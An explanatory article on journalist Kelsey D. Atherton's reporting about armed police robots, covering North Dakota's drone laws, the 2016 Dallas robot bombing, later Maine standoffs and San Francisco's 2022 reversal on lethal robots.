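# Kelsey D. Atherton on police robots and the domestic use of lethal robots

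## Who is Kelsey D. Atherton, and what has Atherton written about armed police machines?

Kelsey D. Atherton is an American journalist who covers military technology, especially aerial drones and ground robots. Most of his work is about armies, but a smaller part, written mainly for Popular Science, is about what happens when American police departments arm remote-controlled machines. He wrote about the Dallas police killing a gunman in July 2016 with a bomb on a robot's arm, and about the November 2022 vote by San Francisco's supervisors to let the city's police do something similar in an emergency.

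Atherton studied political science and history at Tulane University and began at Popular Science in February 2013. According to his author page there, he was a full-time contributor until October 2016, then a staff writer for about a year, and later a regular freelancer. He also spent two years as a staff writer at C4ISRNET, a defence industry trade outlet, and wrote his own newsletter, Wars of Future Past. From early on, he liked to debunk drone scares. One of his Popular Science articles fact-checks a rumour that drones were hunting Christopher Dorner, a fugitive former police officer, and another is titled *Stop Calling It The Drone Memo*.

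In November 2023 Atherton left freelance journalism for a full-time job at the Center for International Policy, a think tank. *International Policy Journaling*, Atherton's newsletter post of July 2025, describes the work as editing and promoting the centre's International Policy Journal, which publishes progressive ideas about foreign policy.

His writing on police machines predates that move. Three Popular Science articles and an interview are relevant here. *No, North Dakota Isn’t Outfitting Police Drones With Tasers* appeared in late August 2015. *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?* appeared on 11 July 2016, four days after the Dallas shootings began. *Armed police robots will be a threat to public safety. Here’s why* followed the San Francisco vote of 29 November 2022. The interview, for the podcast Flash Forward in 2021, was about war, but it includes Atherton's clearest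 account of what a war robot is.

### Bomb-disposal robots and how police came to own them

The machine in Dallas was a bomb-disposal robot, a small vehicle with a camera and a gripping arm, which a technician drives from a safe distance. In a Popular Science article on Dallas, Atherton explains that the operator of an Andros, the type used there, can control it by fibre-optic cable, wire or radio. Many bomb squads prefer a cable because it isn't affected by radio interference. The operator uses the robot to inspect a suspicious package, so that an explosion would destroy the robot instead of killing someone. The arm can also carry a device to a place where it can go off safely. Some models have a microphone and speaker that police can use to talk to a cornered suspect. The robots can cost six figures.

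Popular Science's first-day report, *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect*, pointed out that bomb disposal robots often carry explosive charges, which technicians use to blow up other bombs. Police therefore need no new hardware to kill someone with such a robot.

Some of the other attachments are also close to weapons. The manufacturer Pedsco told The Intercept for *How the Dallas Police Used an Improvised Killer Robot to Take Down the Sniper* (2016) that the robots often have mounts for shotguns and for disruptors, which are water cannons for breaking bombs apart. Pedsco also recalled a 1993 case in which police in Prince George's County used a robot's water cannon to disarm a suspect hiding in a closet, 23 years before Dallas police used a robot to kill one.

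Atherton explains that police got such machines partly through war surplus. US forces used bomb robots heavily against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. When those forces drew down in the 2010s, a federal programme that passes surplus military goods to local police offered the robots too. In a 2022 article for Popular Science, Atherton placed the robots in a longer history of equipment moving from irregular wars to police work. Rubber bullets derive from the wooden bullets of British Hong Kong and from British practice in Northern Ireland, and police forces now also have the heavy armoured trucks that protected soldiers from mines.

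The surplus programme accounts for only some of the robots, and Atherton claimed only that it "bolstered" their spread. David Klinger, one of the experts in Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?*, said that bomb squads had owned robots of this kind for decades. Manufacturers also sell directly to police, and one manufacturer, RoboteX, told The Intercept that it had customers among Texas departments. Atherton himself wrote that the Dallas robot had been with the city's police since 2008. That is too early for it to have come from the drawdowns he describes, so ending the transfer of surplus would not have kept it out of Dallas.

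Atherton did not object in principle to the military giving bomb robots to police. He thought they were unusual among surplus military equipment because soldiers and police use them for the same job, and even train on them together. "I don't think anyone's particularly upset that bomb squad robots exist," he said on Flash Forward.

### War robots, remote control and autonomy

When asked on the podcast what a war robot is, Atherton said that nobody in the military uses the phrase, and that officers talk about unmanned aerial vehicles or remotely controlled combat vehicles. He defined a war robot broadly as a machine that a military uses, "under some form of human direction", to produce an effect. He said "effect" is a euphemism, meaning that the machine "will find someone and either put a weapon on them" or direct other people to do so.

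Atherton's definition of a war robot depends on what the machine is for, not on whether it makes decisions. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who spoke on the same programme, gave the usual definition of one as a weapon that can "select and engage human targets without direct human oversight". Rose Eveleth, the host, noted that the military drones and robot dogs of the day did not qualify, since a person still made the decisions. The Dallas robot did not qualify either. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, complained in 2016 that most press coverage had glossed over the fact that the machine was a remote-controlled vehicle. It would fit Atherton's definition of a war robot if an army, rather than a police department, had been using it.

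Atherton expected the line between the two kinds to blur. He said remotely controlled warfare might give way to "remotely directed warfare" in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A robot might walk beside a squad, pick out something to shoot and send a notice to a soldier's tablet, where the soldier would tap yes or no. A person would still make the final decision, but would decide much less than someone controlling the robot remotely. The police cases of 2016 and 2022 involved nothing close to this.

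In the interview, Atherton mainly worried that when a weapon makes violence seem less risky to the side using it, commanders and politicians become more likely to encourage its use, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. Adapting the saying about the man with a hammer, he argued that whoever decides which hammers to build is also deciding which problems people will later try to solve with "robot violence". He was talking about armies, but both arguments also apply to police, and a police chief with an armed robot faces the same lowered risk. A podcast interview cannot show how much that would affect a chief's decisions.

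### The Taser drones of North Dakota

Despite that worry, Atherton's first article on armed police machines was meant to calm people down. In late August 2015, The Daily Beast's *First State Legalizes Taser Drones for Cops, Thanks to a Lobbyist* reported that police in North Dakota could now legally fly drones with "everything from Tasers to tear gas" on board. The Verge and Reason ran similar headlines. The law, House Bill 1328, was mostly about surveillance, and its main effect was to make police get a warrant before using a drone to look for evidence. Its only clause on weapons, which appears in the state code in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Surveillance by Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, forbids police agencies to authorise a drone "armed with any lethal weapons". The law did not mention less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets, which police use to disable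 people rather than kill them.

Atherton replied in Popular Science that the state had banned one class of weapon and authorised nothing. He wrote that a bill about surveillance would be an odd way to encourage Tasers on drones. He obtained a marked-up copy of the bill from February 2015 that belonged to its sponsor, Republican representative Rick Becker. Based on the handwritten notes, legislators seemed to have considered dropping the section on force.

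He then described the limits on the Grand Forks County Sheriff's Department's drone unit. Its written policy prohibited "any type of projectile, chemical agent, or electrical current weapon" on its aircraft, which excluded Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets. In November 2012 the Federal Aviation Administration had let the department fly drones under an exemption that belonged to the University of North Dakota, and a university committee with 15 voting members reviewed the flights. The university had modelled the committee on the boards that vet research on human subjects. "The police here are subordinate to the university," Atherton wrote. He had learned of the committee on a press trip in 2013, and he disclosed that the state's commerce department had paid for the trip.

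Atherton wrote that any drone use in North Dakota had to go through the university's board. The evidence for this is good for Grand Forks County but thin for the rest of the state, because the details he gave tie the board only to the university and that county's sheriff. His source for the policy, Alan Frazier, was a professor at the university, a deputy in the drone unit and a voting member of the committee, so he helped oversee a unit he worked in. People at the university also disagreed about weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Dakota becomes first state to legalize weaponized police drones*, the director of the university's degree programme in uncrewed aircraft had testified against a full ban on arming police drones.

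An early text of the bill from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly included such a ban, which covered "any lethal or nonlethal weapons" and listed pepper spray, bean bag guns and sound-based weapons among them. According to Becker in NPR's *North Dakota Law Aims To Set Parameters For Police Use Of Drones* (2015), police lobbyists had helped to defeat an earlier version in 2013. In 2015 they offered not to oppose the bill if the committee removed the ban on nonlethal weapons, which it did. The case against Atherton rests on this bargain, which his article does not discuss.

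Jennifer Cook of the American Civil Liberties Union's North Dakota branch made that case in High Plains Reader's *North Dakota’s groundbreaking drones law may be changed* (2015). She accepted that police could already put less-lethal weapons on drones before the law passed. But legislators had considered a ban on all weapons and chosen to keep only half of it, and she called the result "a stamp of approval". Becker disagreed, although he had wanted the full ban. He told the same paper that nothing in the bill was permissive and that it had simply come out "less restrictive than it went in".

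Becker and Atherton were right about the bill's text, because a ban on lethal weapons does not authorize the use of other weapons. Police Magazine's *North Dakota OKs Less-Lethal Drones* (2015) was wrong to say that the bill "explicitly" allowed non-lethal force. Cook had the stronger point about what would follow. A police department that asked its lawyers about pepper spray on a drone would learn that the legislature had considered a prohibition and removed it at the request of the police. Michael Reitan, the president of the state's Peace Officers Association, told NPR that agencies with SWAT teams did want to be able to deliver nonlethal munitions to a barricaded suspect, and mentioned pepper spray from a drone.

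Reitan doubted that anyone would put a Taser on a drone, because the weapon trails wires and a small drone is an unsteady platform. He also thought the ban on lethal weapons covered rubber bullets and beanbags, because they sometimes kill. He was president of the association whose lobbyist had helped write the amendment, yet he read it more strictly than most of the press did. Tasers can kill too, and NPR's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015) cited a Guardian count of at least 39 people killed by police Tasers in the United States in the first eight months of that year.

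Atherton qualified his account, writing that police guidelines do not have the full effect of law and that the situation he described was "certainly subject to change". Becker and Mac Schneider, the Democratic leader in the state senate, said they would seek a ban on less-lethal weapons in 2017. No such ban became law, and the clause kept its 2015 wording for ten years.

North Dakota later changed its law in the opposite direction. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) passed by 91 votes to 0 in the House and 46 to 0 in the Senate, and the governor signed it on 28 April 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1613* (2025). Police may now use a less-lethal weapon on a drone or a robot if a person controls the weapon remotely and it cannot fire autonomously. The agency must first adopt a policy that names who can authorise force. Lethal weapons on drones remain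 illegal, but police may use a remotely controlled lethal weapon on a ground robot to deal with an explosive or other dangerous object, or to prevent an imminent and substantial risk of death or serious injury, if an officer on the spot could lawfully use lethal force.

The House had first approved a flat ban on robots with lethal weapons. Jesse Jahner, the sheriff of Cass County, objected that the regional bomb squad's robot carries a "disruptor cannon", which he called a lethal weapon, and that under the ban technicians might have to handle bombs by hand. His testimony is in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), which also cover the Senate's hearings. The Senate then added the exceptions, which cover people as well as bombs.

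The Senate also narrowed the definition of "robot". TechND, which represents the state's technology sector, had complained that the draft would cover remote-controlled bomb-disposal units, and proposed a definition that excluded manually controlled machines. The Senate adopted it almost word for word, and North Dakota law defines a robot as a machine that works "in whole or in part autonomously". A bomb-disposal robot that an officer steers throughout may not meet that definition, in which case the new limits on lethal robots do not apply to the kind of machine that Dallas police used.

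## What happened in Dallas in 2016, and why did Atherton say the danger was the bomb?

On the evening of 7 July 2016, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest against the police killings of two Black men, Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. The march was peaceful and nearly over when Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, got out of an SUV wearing body armour and opened fire on the police with a rifle. This was at about 8:57 p.m., according to Police1's *Timeline* of the attack. Johnson killed three Dallas officers in the first round of shooting, then shot and killed a transit officer from behind. He got into El Centro College, a community college, and fired from a second-floor window, killing a police sergeant in the street.

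Officers followed a trail of Johnson's blood through the building and cornered him off a hallway. The standoff lasted a little over four hours, from about 9:15 p.m. to about 1:28 a.m. Police video shows that it took place in a college hallway, but Atherton's 2022 article for Popular Science places it in a parking garage, as many early reports did, and gives its length as five hours.

The same article says the gunman fired on seven police officers and killed five, but seven is too low. Johnson killed five officers and wounded nine more, along with two civilians. NBC DFW reported that Dallas police chief David Brown said the following Monday that four of the nine were Dallas police, three were transit officers and two were college police. Ten years later, FOX 4's *Dallas police ambush 10-year anniversary tributes honor fallen officers* gave the same totals. The FBI's entry on the attack, which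 the homeland security school CHDS quotes on its website, lists only seven wounded officers. The FBI may have left out the two college police, but that is a guess.

### The decision to use the robot

Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson for about four hours. Negotiators usually work by phone from a safe room, but Gordon was in the hallway about 30 feet from Johnson, who was firing through drywall. Gordon kept moving so that Johnson could not aim at his voice. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, an interview for the tenth anniversary, Gordon recalled offering Johnson a chance to speak to television crews. "The talking is over," Johnson replied. Brown told CNN that Johnson had laughed, sung and asked how many officers he had killed. Brown thought Johnson seemed delusional, while Gordon found him "very lucid, very sane, very determined". Both concluded that he wouldn't surrender.

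WFAA, a Dallas television station, reconstructed what happened next in 2021 from police video and interviews with officers. The tactical team considered firing a .50-calibre rifle at Johnson but decided it was too dangerous inside the college. Coming through the ceiling or down the outside of the building would have exposed the officers. The team also ruled out waiting, because Johnson might charge them in the narrow hallway.

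Brown had turned down the team's earlier ideas and asked for one he could approve. "I didn't create that idea," he later told the Bush Center about the robot. He said the officers worked out the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. He asked how much explosive they meant to use and, DW reported, told them, "Don't bring the building down." The idea may not have been entirely new to them. 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016) reports that a source at the federal agency that deals with explosives told ABC News that police had practised the method but never used it.

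Officers put about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1 that had cost the department $151,000. The police had told Johnson the robot was carrying a phone. Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway, watching Johnson through its camera, and pressed the detonator twice without effect. As he pressed it a third time, a colleague pressed a backup detonator, and the explosion killed Johnson.

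Brown said the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma" for him and he would make it again. He told people who asked why police hadn't tried tear gas that they were asking "from comfort and safety away from the incident", according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016). His reply may be fair to the officers in the hallway, but it doesn't explain why gas would have failed. Brown also disclosed that two students had hidden in the college overnight, too frightened to come out, so at least two bystanders were in the building when police set off the charge.

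### The grand jury

In Dallas, a grand jury has to examine every police shooting. In 2018, one declined to charge the officers who had used the robot, CBS News reported in *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. A grand jury decides only whether to bring charges, so it did not set a rule for when police may use a bomb.

The public learned little from the process. During the investigation, officials refused requests from the Associated Press and other outlets for the autopsies, ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations. WFAA asked for the whole file in October 2018, and police and city officials resisted for more than two years, although the state's attorney general had sided with the station. Most of what is known about the decision comes from the officers who took part in it and defend it. Gordon still called it the right decision in 2026. The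 video does support them on one important point, that Johnson kept firing at officers who had almost no cover.

### Why the bomb mattered more than the robot

Atherton's article in Popular Science came out three days after the killing, on the day Dallas police confirmed which model of robot they had used. Its subheading is "It's not the bot, it's the bomb".

Atherton began by playing down the robot, which had only delivered the bomb in Dallas. Several roboticists said much the same that week. Red Whittaker of Carnegie Mellon University told Scientific American that using the robot was no different from "pulling a trigger or throwing a grenade". Atherton would accept the comparison to pulling a trigger, but his worry starts with the grenade, because American police do not throw grenades meant to kill.

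Soldiers had also used the method before. Atherton cited Peter W. Singer, who writes about robots in war, as saying that American troops in Iraq had put explosives on an $8,000 robot and used it against insurgents. In a later interview with the Bangor Daily News (2018), Singer said that troops in the mid-2000s had taped a Claymore mine to a robot and driven it down an alley to kill an insurgent, so that no soldier had to go in. The troops were improvising too. Singer told The Intercept that the tactic was "not established doctrine in the military at all", so Dallas police were not copying a standard military practice.

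Atherton thought the cost might discourage police from using a robot this way again. He priced the Andros at roughly $200,000 and argued that a department should keep it for suspicious packages rather than turn it into "a one-use bomb cart". This is the weakest part of the article, because the explosion damaged only the robot's arm, as he reported in 2022, and Brown said a few days after the attack that the machine still worked. The cost of a repair will not deter a police chief for long when officers' lives are at risk.

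Atherton's main point was that American police have handguns, shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, but "explosives intended to kill are notably absent". The nearest thing they have is the flash-bang grenade, which stuns people with light and noise and has badly hurt small children. He did not explain why a bomb is worse than a rifle when the target is the same person, but his examples suggest the reason is that a blast harms whoever is near it. He granted that the Dallas bomb killed only its target. But Brown's instruction not to bring the building down, and the two students hiding in it, suggest that this took some luck as well as care.

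Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, made the same point. He told Har and Lauer (2022), for *Police can now legally use killer robots and they’ve already deployed them*, that police who need lethal force often have better options than a robot, because bombs can damage buildings and hurt other people. He thought the added risk would be too much for many departments, especially in cities.

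### Helicopters and SWAT teams

To consider whether other departments would copy Dallas, Atherton looked at the history of police helicopters. New York's police got their first one in 1948, and over the following decades many other departments bought helicopters to patrol and to watch events on the ground. In 1985, after a gunfight with MOVE, a radical group living in a rowhouse, Philadelphia police dropped two small bombs on the house from a helicopter. The resulting fire destroyed it and 65 other houses. Police departments kept flying helicopters, but according to Atherton the bombing did not encourage others to drop bombs from them. Police might likewise conclude that Dallas was "a weird, extreme case" and not repeat it.

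The comparison holds in one respect, since in both cities police used a machine they already owned for harmless work to deliver a bomb. But the results were very different. The Philadelphia bomb burned down a neighbourhood, which gave any chief an obvious reason not to repeat it. Dallas police killed the man they meant to kill, no other officer died, and the grand jury brought no charges. In a December 2016 report quoted in The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots*, NBC News argued that this success and the lack of legal trouble had signalled to police commanders across the country that the tactic was viable. If police repeat only the tactics that went well, the MOVE bombing is a poor guide to what would follow Dallas.

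Atherton's second example pointed the other way. He wrote that police tend to respond to attacks on police by changing what they do, "often in ways that increase ...". SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that departments send to sieges and raids, began as a response to sniper attacks on police and are now standard across the country. Johnson was also a sniper attacking police, so the parallel is close. But Atherton gave no dates or sources for this history, and he did not discuss an important difference between SWAT teams and the Dallas bomb. A SWAT team is a permanent unit with staff and a budget, which gives a department a reason to find work for it. The bomb needed no new unit or equipment, so another department could decide to do the same and nobody outside would know until it happened.

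Atherton did not choose between the two histories. His headline is a question, and he wrote that the tactic might remain a single case or become "part of a police force's arsenal". He quoted New York's police commissioner, who had no problem with the bomb "as it was used in Dallas" and stressed the particular circumstances. But the article ends with the SWAT example, which leaves the reader more worried than reassured.

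In 2016 Atherton cited the MOVE bombing in Philadelphia as evidence that a shocking tactic may not spread. In his 2022 article on San Francisco, he wrote that Dallas "fit into a larger pattern" of police using explosives, with Philadelphia as the most notorious case. Both readings are possible, but two bombings 31 years apart are weak evidence of a pattern.

### First reactions from Singer, Joh and Calo

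Scholars whom reporters often consulted that week agreed that the killing was probably a first. Popular Science reported on the first day that Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, had said this might be the first time American police had used a robot to kill a suspect. Ryan Calo, who studies robotics law at the University of Washington, told WGBH (2016) that he knew of no earlier intentional killing of this kind.

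The closest police precedent Singer found was in Tennessee. According to his account, reported in *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (Halcli and Frazee, 2016), officers there used a robot in 2011 to fire tear gas into a suspect's mobile home, which then burned to the ground. The suspect escaped unharmed. The case fits Atherton's argument better than Singer's, because the danger came from what the robot delivered and the police had not meant to start a fire.

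Calo did not think that Dallas raised any new legal issue. Roberts (2016) reported his view in *Why It’s Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot*: people accept that police may sometimes kill but expect them to use guns, and would have been just as unsettled if officers had dropped an anvil on Johnson. Atherton similarly saw the weapon as the novelty, but he thought the weapon itself was dangerous, whereas Calo attributed the unease to its unfamiliarity. Calo's own warning was about robots. He said that if police took armed robots or drones to routine stops, they would be less aware of their surroundings and the encounters would escalate more easily. Atherton's 2016 article does not discuss this, although the effect of distance on the people using a weapon became his main concern in the podcast interview five years later.

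Pete Blair, who ran a centre at Texas State University that trains police to respond to gunmen, was the most willing to make a prediction. He told Halcli and Frazee, "Once an example's been set, you tend to see other people follow that example."

### Have police killed with a robot since?

As of early 2023, Dallas was the only known case of local police in the United States using a robot to kill a suspect, according to Carpenter (2023) in the Fortune article *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*. Lomax remembered a "spray of doom" about police robots in the six months after Dallas. He told Har and Lauer that after that he heard little about police using them against suspects until the San Francisco vote.

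No other police killing by robot has become widely known since Dallas. Another would probably make national news, which is a reason to think there has been none. That isn't proof, because no federal agency tracks how often police use robots to kill or injure people. Police1's July 2026 interview with Gordon still described Dallas as the first such killing and named no second, but the interview marked the anniversary and wasn't a search for other cases.

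Police have used robots to deliver explosives at least twice more, both times in Maine. Carpenter described these as attempts to destroy property and clear a path to the suspect, and wrote that neither blast caused serious injuries. The first case was more dangerous than this account suggests.

In June 2018 Michael Grendell, a 61-year-old man in the small town of Dixmont, shot at a neighbour's truck and house. The neighbour, a close friend, believed Grendell was having a mental health crisis and called the police to get him help. Grendell stayed indoors through the night. He began firing at officers after they smashed one of his windows with a pole fixed to an armoured vehicle. Some hours later police sent a robot with an explosive to bring down a wall so that they could see where he was, and they decided to try to place the charge inside the house. Grendell shot the robot at the window,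 but police detonated the charge anyway, and the whole house collapsed with him in it.

Grendell climbed out of the wreckage and picked up a rifle. The police ordered him to drop it, then shot him in the face and torso. He survived, though his lawyer believed he would have died if the robot had got any closer. According to the Bangor Daily News, the sergeant who set off the charge went on leave with the two troopers who shot Grendell, as state police rules require of officers who have used deadly force. Grendell sued, and the state settled for $400,000. WGAN's *Maine man whose house was blown up during standoff settles suit* reports that he claimed hearing loss and cognitive damage, though either the explosion or the gunshot to his face could have caused those injuries.

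In the second case, in April 2020, police used a small charge to blow the door off a home. The suspect came out through the damaged doorway and fired a weapon, and police shot him dead. In Dixmont, a charge that police intended for one wall flattened a house with a man inside. Neither case was a killing by robot, but the Dixmont explosion is better evidence for Atherton's warning about explosives than anything that happened in Dallas.

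So far, events have followed his helicopter example more closely than his SWAT example. How much we can learn from that depends on how often police face a standoff like the one in Dallas, where a man who had already killed five officers was still shooting, had no hostages and had refused for hours to surrender. If such standoffs are very rare, ten years without a second killing by a police robot is weak evidence of what a police chief would do in the next one.

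## What did San Francisco decide in 2022, and why did Atherton oppose arming police robots?

The Dallas police chief approved the bomb plan himself during the standoff. Since 2022, a police chief in California has needed elected officials to agree to such a plan beforehand under AB 481, a September 2021 state law on military-type equipment. The law covers equipment that police departments already own as well as what they want to buy, and it lists remotely piloted ground vehicles, which include bomb-disposal robots.

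In San Francisco the approval must come from the Board of Supervisors, the city's eleven-member legislature. Under the law, as set out in the board's *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), the police must write a policy stating the authorised uses of each type of equipment, and must return to the board before using anything in a way it has not approved. The board may approve equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and it reviews the policy every year.

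### How deadly force got into the draft

The first police draft, from May 2022, did not address whether robots could use lethal force. According to Mission Local (2022), Aaron Peskin, who chaired the board's Rules Committee, added a sentence barring the police from using robots for any kind of force against people. A week later the police crossed it out in red and replaced it with one allowing robots as a "deadly force option" when an imminent risk to the lives of the public or officers outweighed any other force option. Peskin agreed to the change because the department had convinced him that "there could be scenarios where deployment of lethal force was the only option". The committee accepted the draft unanimously.

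So the police asked for the power in writing only after a supervisor had tried to rule it out. In the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that followed the drafting, argued that the first draft left the願power unmentioned to keep the option open. That might not have been enough, since the law requires approval for each manner of use. But a policy that permitted robots in "critical incidents", as the later drafts did, would have given police lawyers a basis for claiming approval. San Francisco was unusual mainly because it debated the issue in public. Jennifer Tu, a fellow at the Quaker organisation, told Mission Local that most California departments had not mentioned robots in their policies at all.

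The San Francisco Police Department owned 17 robots, of which 12 worked. Its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* (2023) lists seven models, from a heavy Remotec machine with a lifting arm, which cost about $268,000, to small throwable robots that let officers see and hear inside a building before they enter. It also lists more than 22 pounds of detonating cord, an explosive that police use to breach doors, so, as in Dallas, the police already had everything they would need to arm a robot. A spokesman told Mission Local that the department had never used its robots to attack anyone and had no "specific plan" for how one would deliver lethal force.

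The draft also caused a dispute over rifles. The police first left all 608 of their semi-automatic assault rifles out of the inventory, then added them when Peskin objected. They later removed 375 again because the chief considered those standard issue. AB 481 gave supervisors the chance to catch such omissions, but they still had to notice them and insist on corrections.

### The first vote and the city's case

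The supervisors tightened the robot clause on 29 November before voting on it. The new wording required officers to have tried other kinds of force or de-escalation, or to have considered them and concluded that they would not work. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise a killing. Atherton, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle, wrote that two officers could do so, but the ordinance lists three. KQED reported that officers would have to try the alternatives first, but the wording also let them use the robot after only considering and rejecting them.

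The board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton voted against.

Peskin argued in defence that the police might one day face a "virtually unimaginable emergency" in which they needed to stop someone from doing further harm. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief, William Scott, called the robots "a last resort option" and pointed to the growing frequency of mass violence. The department added that it had no plans to fit robots with guns. A robot might instead carry an explosive charge to breach a building, or to "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person. The department classed such a charge as an intermediate use of force, or a higher level if it killed or seriously injured someone.

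That account is milder than the clause itself, which dealt only with deadly force. It also assumes that police can control what an explosive charge does, but the collapsed house in Dixmont, Maine, suggests that they sometimes can't.

Some opponents objected to the distance a robot puts between police and the person they harm. At the meeting, Ronen argued that a robot "creates this false distance that makes killing the individual easier" (quoted in Axios, *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force*, 2022). Tu made the same point to Mission Local, contrasting hurting someone in front of you with hurting someone "via a video screen". Neither offered evidence of how much this distance matters.

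### The reversal of 6 December

A San Francisco ordinance needs two votes at separate meetings. The second is usually a formality, but this one was contested. 48 Hills (2022) reported that 44 community and civil liberties groups had signed a letter against the policy, that Gordon Mar would switch his vote, and that Preston considered the first vote illegal. On 5 December the three supervisors who had voted no joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall. KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill* reported that one local group, which had worked on police violence for six years, complained that it had heard of the first vote only a few days beforehand.

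Accounts of what happened next differ. The American Friends Service Committee wrote that the board banned killer robots by 8 votes to 3. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), reported a unanimous vote for the ban. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show that the board took several votes that afternoon, which explains the discrepancy.

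Peskin first moved to strike out the conditions added a week earlier, and the motion passed 6 to 5. Read literally, this would have left the looser police clause in force, which may be why Ronen and Walton voted against it. The board then unanimously rescinded the vote on Ronen's motion. Peskin next moved to add the words "robots will not be used as a deadly force option", and that amendment passed 8 to 3, with Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani opposed. All eleven supervisors then approved the whole equipment policy, including the ban.

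Five supervisors had changed sides: Peskin, Mar, Connie Chan, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai. Mar said he did not think arming robots would make people safer. He had also grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Mandelman thought the board had already spent "far too much time" on the subject. More people were paying attention by the second vote, a week after the first, but no new facts about robots had emerged, and some officials cited the lack of new facts as a reason not to reverse.

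Because the text was new, it needed one more vote. The board passed it 10 to 1 on 13 December, with Dorsey against, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for that day. Mayor London Breed, who had defended the original policy, signed the ordinance on 22 December, and it took effect a month later.

### What the policy says now

On 6 December the board also sent a copy of the ordinance, cut down to the part about robots, to the Rules Committee for more discussion. There is no sign that anything came of it. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists only two policies that the board has approved under AB 481, the one from December 2022 and a later one for drones. On 30 June 2026 the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to let the police keep using the equipment described in that report, according to the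 San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026).

Peskin first proposed barring robots from using any force against a person, but the ban that passed forbids only deadly force. Since the police had described a charge meant to disorient someone as an intermediate use of force, they could try to argue that the ban doesn't cover such a charge. That argument would be a poor one after Dixmont, but Peskin's first wording would have ruled it out.

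The board can also change the policy at any time. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still considered the result more than a delay. He argued in San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* that any later compromise would have to start from a ban, so it would be much more restrictive than the first bill.

In 2025 the police deployed only their throwable robots, seven times, to find suspects during searches and other dangerous operations, and reported no injuries. They held two public meetings about their equipment in February 2026 and received no comments at either, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The yearly review depends on someone taking an interest and on the police reporting on time. AFSC complained in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire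 Surveillance Drones* that the first annual report, due in January 2024, did not appear until June.

### Atherton's arguments against arming the robots

Atherton's 2022 article for Popular Science covers only the vote of 29 November and treats the permission as settled. He concluded that San Francisco was "solving for a problem that does not meaningfully exist" and turning "a genuinely non-lethal tool into a threat". The later reversal doesn't affect most of his reasons, which would apply to any city considering the same step.

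Atherton's most distinctive argument is that if people know police may use a robot to kill them, it becomes harder to use one to end a crisis peacefully. He described a 2015 case in which the California Highway Patrol used a bomb-disposal robot to take a pizza to a man with a knife on a highway overpass, and the man came down.

This is plausible, but he asserted it without evidence. He quoted no negotiator and gave no example of a suspect who turned a robot away out of fear. The pizza delivery took place a year before Dallas, so it cannot show how people respond once they know that a robot has killed someone. If that knowledge does put people off, the Dallas killing had presumably had much of that effect already, because it was national news. Suspects also talk to police negotiators knowing that other officers nearby have rifles.

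Atherton left out the best evidence for his view, which is that Dallas police told Micah Johnson the robot was bringing him a phone. Anyone who has heard that story has good reason to be suspicious of a robot carrying a phone or a pizza. The lie may have harmed later negotiations more than any vote in San Francisco could, although nobody seems to have measured either effect.

Atherton was more convincing about the examples speakers raised at the hearing, which were the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas and the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. In Las Vegas, he wrote, police already had explosives with them and used them to get through the doors. In Uvalde, a bomb would have endangered the children who were waiting for police to come in. The American Friends Service Committee also wrote that questioning had exposed the weakness of the Las Vegas example. Timing is also a problem in many mass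 shootings, because police have to fetch a robot, fit a charge and drive it to the right place. In Dallas, they had more than four hours.

But Dallas is also the obvious counterexample to Atherton's claim that the problem did not meaningfully exist. Police there faced a gunman they could not easily reach, as Atherton himself described earlier in the same article. Peskin's argument did not depend on such an emergency being likely. Under AB 481, a city that wants its police to have this option in a similar emergency has to grant it in advance, which is a better reason for a standing permission than anything the supervisors said about Las Vegas.

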